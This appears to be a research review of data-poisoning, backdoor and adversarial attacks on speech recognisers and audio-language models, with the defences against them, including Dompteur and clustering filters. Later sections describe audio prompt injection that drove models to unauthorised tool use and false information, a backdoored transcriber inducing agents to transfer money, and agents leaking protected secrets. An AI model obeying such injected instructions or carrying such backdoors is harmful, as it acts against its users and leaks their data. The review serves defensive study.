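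Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that checking the training data by hand would not stop the attack. Their test doesn't fully support this, because nobody asked the listeners to look for tampering. When the team set no limit on the noise, the speech in the altered frames had only about 1.6 times as much energy as the noise, and a person listening for short bursts of noise might well notice them. At the error rate in the test, a checker who only compared the words with the labels would have flagged about 50 of the 388 recordings. It is unclear how many of these errors the poison caused, because the team included five unaltered recordings but doesn't report how well people transcribed them.

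The attack succeeds less often when the noise is better hidden. Its success rate was 80% with a margin of 50 decibels above the hearing thresholds, 43.3% with 30 decibels and zero with 20. Aghakhani and colleagues described the poison as "inconspicuous" in their preprint but dropped the word from the published abstract.

A better argument against manual checks is that large training sets contain too many recordings. That doesn't apply to TIDIGITS, because one person could listen to its roughly four hours of training recordings in a day.

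### Later attacks on large speech models

Since VenoMave, researchers have planted errors in recognisers that can transcribe any sentence, but they have usually assumed a more powerful attacker. In *GhostWord*, the attacker covers one word of a training recording with a faint noise of about 0.4 seconds and replaces that word in the transcript. An already trained model that is trained further, or fine-tuned, on this data later writes the attacker's word wherever the noise occurs. With 10% of the recordings poisoned, this worked in 89.3% of cases on average across several models, including Whisper. With 1% poisoned, it worked in 65.9% of cases on the small version of Whisper. Unlike VenoMave, GhostWord needs false transcripts and a way to add the noise to the victim's audio.

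Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, attacked a speech language model, which connects an audio encoder to a language model. They added typewriter clicks to 5% of the training recordings and gave those recordings the same false transcript. When the clicks were present, the trained model output that transcript in 99.2% of cases. Poisoning only the encoder's training worked in 95.9% of cases, but poisoning only the language model's training never worked. Developers who further train someone else's encoder therefore have good reason to check the audio data.

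An attacker can sometimes poison training data without falsifying transcripts. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked models that extract the meaning of spoken requests, and left the labels unchanged. They poisoned recordings that were difficult for a stand-in model, and reached a success rate of 99.3% with 1.5% of the training data poisoned. Their attack still needs a trigger sound in the input.

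The work closest to VenoMave in method uses poisoning to protect data. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025) aims to let a dataset's owner prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner adds noise to 1% of the recordings, without changing their labels, so that a model trained on the dataset gives prearranged answers to ten secret sounds. The owner computes the noise by aligning the gradients of the altered recordings with the gradients that would teach the model these answers directly.

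This worked on a transformer, a larger and more modern network than VenoMave's victims, even though the training also distorted and mixed the recordings at random. The test detected every model trained on the data for all but one way of generating the secret sounds. But the surrogate and the victim had the same design, and the secret sounds were artificial noise. The training data also had no clean recordings that would train the model toward a competing answer, as the normal "eights" do in VenoMave. The test needs only enough of the ten intended answers to rule out chance. The result shows that clean-label poison without a trigger can affect a modern network, but not that it can make one misrecognize ordinary speech.

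Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, ran the kind of test that is missing for VenoMave. They made a person's voice the trigger, so that any new, unaltered speech by that person sets off the attack. For their main target, the actor Judi Dench, they used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. On recordings from sessions not used in training, the medium-sized Whisper model output "I am hacked" in 90.2% of cases, and the recogniser Parakeet did so in 97.0%. For four other actors, the rate on Whisper was between 50 and 68%.

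However, Krčo and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, one who carries out the fine-tuning, for example as an insider or a dishonest supplier of models. It remains open whether someone who can only alter recordings could make a model mishear everything a chosen person says.

Krčo and colleagues also show how an error in a transcript can lead an AI agent to transfer money. They trained Whisper so that, whenever it transcribed the target's speech, it added an instruction to transfer $5,000. This worked for 93.2% of her recordings. When they passed the altered transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, 48 to 82% led to the transfer, depending on the agent.

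### Defences against poisoned data

Aghakhani and colleagues discuss defences but did not test any against VenoMave. One option is to find and remove outliers in the training data. They argue that this often requires a clean reference dataset, that an attacker who knows the filter can work around it, and that it is impossible when recordings never leave users' devices, as in federated learning.

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues describe a filter that needs no clean reference data. They train a network on the recordings without their labels, sort the recordings into 1,000 clusters by similarity, and discard any recording whose label differs from the majority label in its cluster. In their test, the attacker had added a quiet clap to thousands of Speech Commands recordings and relabelled them "left". The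 filter removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%.

The filter looks for labels that don't match the sound. A VenoMave recording of "nine" still sounds like "nine" apart from a few hundredths of a second, so the filter would probably group it with other "nines" and keep it in the dataset. Nobody seems to have tested this. Fortier and colleagues found a related problem in models that learn several tasks at once. Many filters rely on poisoned recordings forming their own group inside the model, but in these models they did not.

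Repairing a finished model is also difficult. *GhostWord* tested four methods that make a model unlearn a planted error. On average, these reduced the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 29.1%, but the word error rate on clean speech rose from 21.5% to 45.0%. On the small Whisper model, compressing the incoming audio as a low-quality MP3 lowered the success rate from 90.8% to 61.1% without making the transcripts of clean speech worse.

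The effect of further training on clean data varied widely by attack and model. It almost completely removed the voice-activated attack of Krčo and colleagues from the medium-sized Whisper model, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3%, but much of the attack often survived on the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni. With GhostWord, the success rate on the same Whisper model fell only from 93.2% to 89.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean recordings will remove an attack planted in it.

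## Eisenhofer's defence and his view of what real attackers can do

Eisenhofer's defence targets attacks like Imperio, which alter the audio but not the training data. The 2019 press release from Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes an early version. Eisenhofer put an MP3 encoder in front of Kaldi to remove sound below the hearing thresholds, where the file-based attack had hidden its noise. In his tests, Kaldi stopped picking up the hidden commands unless the attacker moved them into the audible range, where a listener could clearly hear the static. The release gives no figures. "We cannot prevent audio files being manipulated by attackers," Eisenhofer said, so he aimed to make the manipulation audible.

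### From an MP3 encoder to Dompteur

Dompteur, French for "tamer", is a modified version of Kaldi that applies this idea. Eisenhofer and colleagues added two filters and retrained the recogniser from scratch on the filtered audio.

The first filter uses the hearing thresholds from the MPEG-1 standard, to which MP3 belongs. It splits the audio into short frames and each frame into frequencies, and applies a mask:

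M(n, k) = 0 if S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

S(n, k) is the level of the sound at frequency k in frame n, H(n, k) is the hearing threshold there, and Φ is a margin in decibels. Multiplying the sound by the mask deletes everything at or below the threshold plus the margin. If a component has a level of 35 decibels where the threshold is 30, the filter keeps it with a margin of 0, because a person could hear it, but deletes it with a margin of 6, because it would have to exceed 36.

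The second filter removes frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which contribute little to speech. On its own, it lowered the word error rate on normal speech from 5.90% to 5.55%. The team chose this band from 36 settings and reported the best of three training runs for each, so some of this small gain may be luck.

Retraining is the main difference from the MP3 version. When the team fed filtered audio to an ordinary Kaldi recogniser, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur, the retrained recogniser, had error rates of 6.10% on filtered audio and 6.33% on unfiltered audio with a margin of 0. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that ordinary Kaldi relies on sound people can't hear and that Dompteur has learned to ignore it. Kaldi's error rate could also have risen because it wasn't trained on filtered audio, but Dompteur was retrained on filtered audio and its error rate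 was only slightly higher on unfiltered audio.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

Many defences against adversarial examples have failed once an attacker took them into account. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore gave their attacker complete knowledge of Dompteur. They started from the file-based attack on Kaldi and extended its gradient calculation to include both filters, so that the attacker wasted no effort on sound the filters would remove. The original attack, which hides its noise below the thresholds, never succeeded against Dompteur.

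The team used 50 recordings of about five seconds each and the target transcription "send secret financial report". They ran every attack at four step sizes and, for each recording, kept the successful attack that added the least noise. The word error rates in the table are for normal speech, and the noise figures are averages over the successful attacks only.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Successful attacks | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
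|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attacker hides the noise | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, attacker doesn't hide it | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

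Removing only what people can't hear stopped none of the attacks, but it made the attacker's noise about five decibels louder than in the hidden attack on Kaldi. Most of the protection comes from the margin, and a filter with a margin of 12 decibels also deletes quiet sounds that people can hear. This is presumably why the system recognizes normal speech less accurately, with the word error rate rising from 5.55% with the band filter alone to 7.83% with a margin of 14 decibels.

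The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. That is the difference between 8.71 decibels for the hidden attack on Kaldi and −15.62 for a margin of 12 decibels, where only two attacks succeeded. The increase of 13.4 decibels at a margin of 6 is more reliable, because 46 attacks succeeded there. It amounts to about 22 times as much noise energy, which still makes it much harder for an attacker to go unnoticed.

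The lack of any successes in 50 attempts at 14 decibels doesn't prove safety either. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the team points out that other recordings or targets might work. The attack also set the gradient to zero wherever the filter was deleting sound, so it had no guidance on when to make a deleted component loud enough to pass. A better search might find sounds that this one missed.

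Results were similar for the other audio the team tried. With a margin of 12 decibels, five of 50 attacks succeeded with birdsong and three with music. Narrowing the frequency band without applying the hearing thresholds hardly changed the amount of noise, because the attacker moved it into the remaining frequencies.

### Whether people notice the noise

To check that people hear the difference, the team recruited 355 participants online. Each participant rated the sound quality of six versions of each of six clips from 0 to 100: the original, a deliberately spoilt copy, a hidden attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 decibels. The team picked the clips whose attacks were least noisy at the 12-decibel margin, which made the test harder for the defence.

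The version of the clip explained about 77% of the variation in ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this as strong support for their claim that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable. However, the figure covers all six versions, including the original and the spoilt copy, and the team had excluded everyone who couldn't tell those two apart. So it doesn't separately measure how much worse the attacks on Dompteur sounded than the attacks on Kaldi.

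Participants could also compare each version with the original. A person who hears an altered song once in a shop can't do that, and may blame the loudspeaker for any noise. People can also notice noise without understanding the command in it. The team's eventual goal is a recogniser that an attacker can fool only with audio in which people hear the attacker's words.

### Playback in a room and poisoned data

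Eisenhofer and colleagues fed every sound directly into the recogniser. They expect attacks played aloud in a room to need much more noise, so a smaller margin might be enough against them, but they left this to future work. The team did not test Imperio against Dompteur, although four of Imperio's five authors also worked on the defence.

Eisenhofer and his colleagues did not test Dompteur against poisoning, and it would probably do little against VenoMave. VenoMave's victim mishears ordinary speech, so the filter has no added noise to remove from the recording. Filtering the training data might weaken the poison. But VenoMave failed even when its noise could rise 20 decibels above the hearing thresholds. Dompteur removed sounds up to at most 14 decibels above them, so much of any working poison would be loud enough to pass.

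### Full control of the input, as a worst case and as a claim

The attacker in Dompteur knows every parameter, can add unlimited noise and can give the recogniser audio as a file. Eisenhofer and colleagues justify the attacker's full knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They justify the unlimited noise by pointing out that an attacker could always replace the whole recording with the spoken command.

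Eisenhofer has since criticised assumptions of this kind. In the abstract of his 2023 thesis, he writes that common threat models don't adequately express the knowledge, capabilities and goals of practical adversaries. In the March 2026 interview with Theobald, he objects that many papers let the attacker fully control a model's input. He argues that this is rare in real systems because the input usually results from several processing steps. His example is malware detection, where the attacker has to write a program that still runs, but the model receives only a list of numbers computed from it. He adds that attackers usually care about the system around the model, including the steps before and after it.

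These positions are mostly compatible. A defence that withstands an attacker with full control also withstands one with less, so assuming full control makes the result safer. In a paper that presents an attack, the same assumption can make the threat look greater than it is. Dompteur's attacker also controls the waveform, not the numbers that enter the neural network, so the attack has to get through the filters and the feature extraction, the kind of processing steps Eisenhofer wants researchers to include.

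In 2021 the team described their threat model as realistic, but by Eisenhofer's later standard, that word fits the assumption of unlimited noise better than the assumption of direct access to a file. The team recommends a margin of at least 12 decibels against this worst-case attacker. This margin raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points. A developer who expects attacks only through a loudspeaker might be accepting those extra errors for protection they don't need.

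### Imperio and VenoMave by his standard

Imperio is realistic about how much the attacker controls. The attacker chooses what the loudspeaker plays but not what reaches the microphone, and the attack accounts for how the room changes the sound. It is less realistic about what the attacker knows, because the attack requires all the recogniser's parameters. The experiments also test only the transcript. In a real voice assistant, the command would still have to get past any wake word, voice check or request for confirmation. Since someone with a loudspeaker could just play a spoken command, Imperio's only advantage is concealment.

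VenoMave fits his standard even better than Imperio, because its attacker doesn't alter the input and the poison has to survive the victim's own feature extraction, frame labelling and training. It also assumes that the attacker can get hundreds of altered recordings into the training set, which is questionable because it depends on how a developer collects and checks data. The attacker's goal is less convincing. It's hard to think of many systems in which making a recogniser mistranscribe one known recording is worth that effort, unless the attacker can also get the system to receive that recording and act on it.

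### The move away from hybrid recognisers

Speech recognisers have also changed. In 2020, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote that hybrid recognisers gave the best results in practice and on typical benchmarks. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, reported that end-to-end models led on most benchmarks, but that a large proportion of commercial systems remained hybrid because accuracy was not the only consideration. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) still describes most commercial services as hybrid, but it cites a 2022 publication by Li for this, so it is weak evidence about 2024.

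Amazon, whose Echo helped make Kaldi an interesting target, has also moved from the hybrid design it had used since 2012 to neural transducers, a type of end-to-end recogniser, according to its 2022 conference slides, *Select On-device Spoken Language Understanding Topics*. Amazon Science's *On-device speech processing makes Alexa faster, lower-bandwidth* describes how the company built a new end-to-end model from scratch for speech recognition on the device itself.

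By March 2026 the change was nearly complete among open models. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) have kept updating their comparison, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, which covers 86 systems, 74 of them open. All the open models turn sound into text with neural networks, and none appears to use the older search through states. Six of the ten most accurate systems on short English recordings use a large language model to write the transcript. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes this as the direction of mainstream speech recognition. The makers of closed systems don't disclose their designs, so some hybrids may well remain in commercial use.

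Imperio and VenoMave both target the states of a hybrid recogniser, so neither would work unchanged on these models. Their underlying ideas depend less on Kaldi. Protopopov's attack on Wav2Vec2, like Imperio, optimises over simulated rooms, and VenoMave's poison sometimes fooled an end-to-end recogniser. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that any recogniser could use Dompteur's filters, but they tested the filters only with Kaldi.

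The steps after recognition have changed even more. Krčo and colleagues describe two common designs, one in which a recogniser passes its transcript to a language model and another in which an audio-language model processes the sound directly. In both, the model can take actions if it has access to tools such as email.

### Hidden instructions in audio

Chen, Wang and colleagues studied attacks on the second design in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026). In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to process as data. Here the material is a recording, such as a clip from the web that a user asks an assistant to summarise. The attacker can alter the recording but cannot see or change the user's request. This is much closer to the partial control Eisenhofer describes, although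 the attacker still needs the parameters of the model or of a closely related one.

The team tested 13 models with requests they had not used to prepare the audio. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96% depending on the kind of misbehaviour, which included refusing to help, spreading false information and using tools without permission. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to manipulate. The team then prepared sounds on openly available models and sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. Attempts to trigger unauthorised tool use succeeded 58, 65 and 41% of the time. These rates are somewhat inflated because the team sent only sounds that had already worked on their own copies of the open models. They also submitted the audio as files and did not test playback in a room or attacks on finished devices.

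Chen and colleagues cite Dompteur as their reason for not hiding noise below the hearing thresholds, since a simple filter can remove it. Instead, they shape their changes to the recording to resemble natural reverberation. This exposes a weakness in Dompteur's strategy, because forcing an attacker into the audible range helps only if the result sounds wrong to people. It is unclear how natural the altered recordings sound, because the team used computed quality scores and no listeners. They computed the scores against a copy of the recording that already had reverberation added, so the scores don't count the echo itself as distortion.

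### A wave of attacks and how to limit the damage

Eisenhofer told Theobald that he expects "a real wave of attacks" when developers integrate models closely into other software and let them operate it. The results of Chen and colleagues make this more plausible, since the same altered recording does more harm when the model processing it can send email. Their results show that such attacks are possible but are not evidence that criminals are using them.

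His own research has moved in this direction, from audio to text. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024), which Eisenhofer and Schönherr co-wrote, studies AI agents with access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The attacker could alter the data in only one of these tools, for instance by sending an email, and tried to make the agent reveal a secret it had been told to protect. All ten agents leaked the secret under at least one of 14 types of attack. The defences reduced the success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 but did not stop the attacks completely for any agent the team tested them on.

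Access to tools made the problem worse. One version of the language model Llama 3.1 leaked a secret in 22.4% of attacks when the secret was in its instructions, and in 63.0% when it was in a tool the model could use. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison still supports the team's conclusion that developers have to test a model together with its tools, because testing the model alone would have missed most of the leaks.

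Eisenhofer's advice follows from the view he held in 2019 that some attacks will succeed. He told Theobald that nobody can make these models completely reliable, and that designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. Dompteur tried to do this by making attacks audible to people. For an agent, the equivalent is to restrict what it can do once fooled, for example by not letting a program that summarises recordings send email.

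One result from Chen and colleagues suggests how much such a restriction could help. They tried to make three models read a user's calendar and email it to the attacker. This worked in 95% and 83% of attempts on two of the models but in only 59% on the third, Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user for confirmation before sending. Nothing required the model to ask, so an attacker might learn to suppress the question. If the email program required confirmation instead, manipulating the model would not be enough to send the email.
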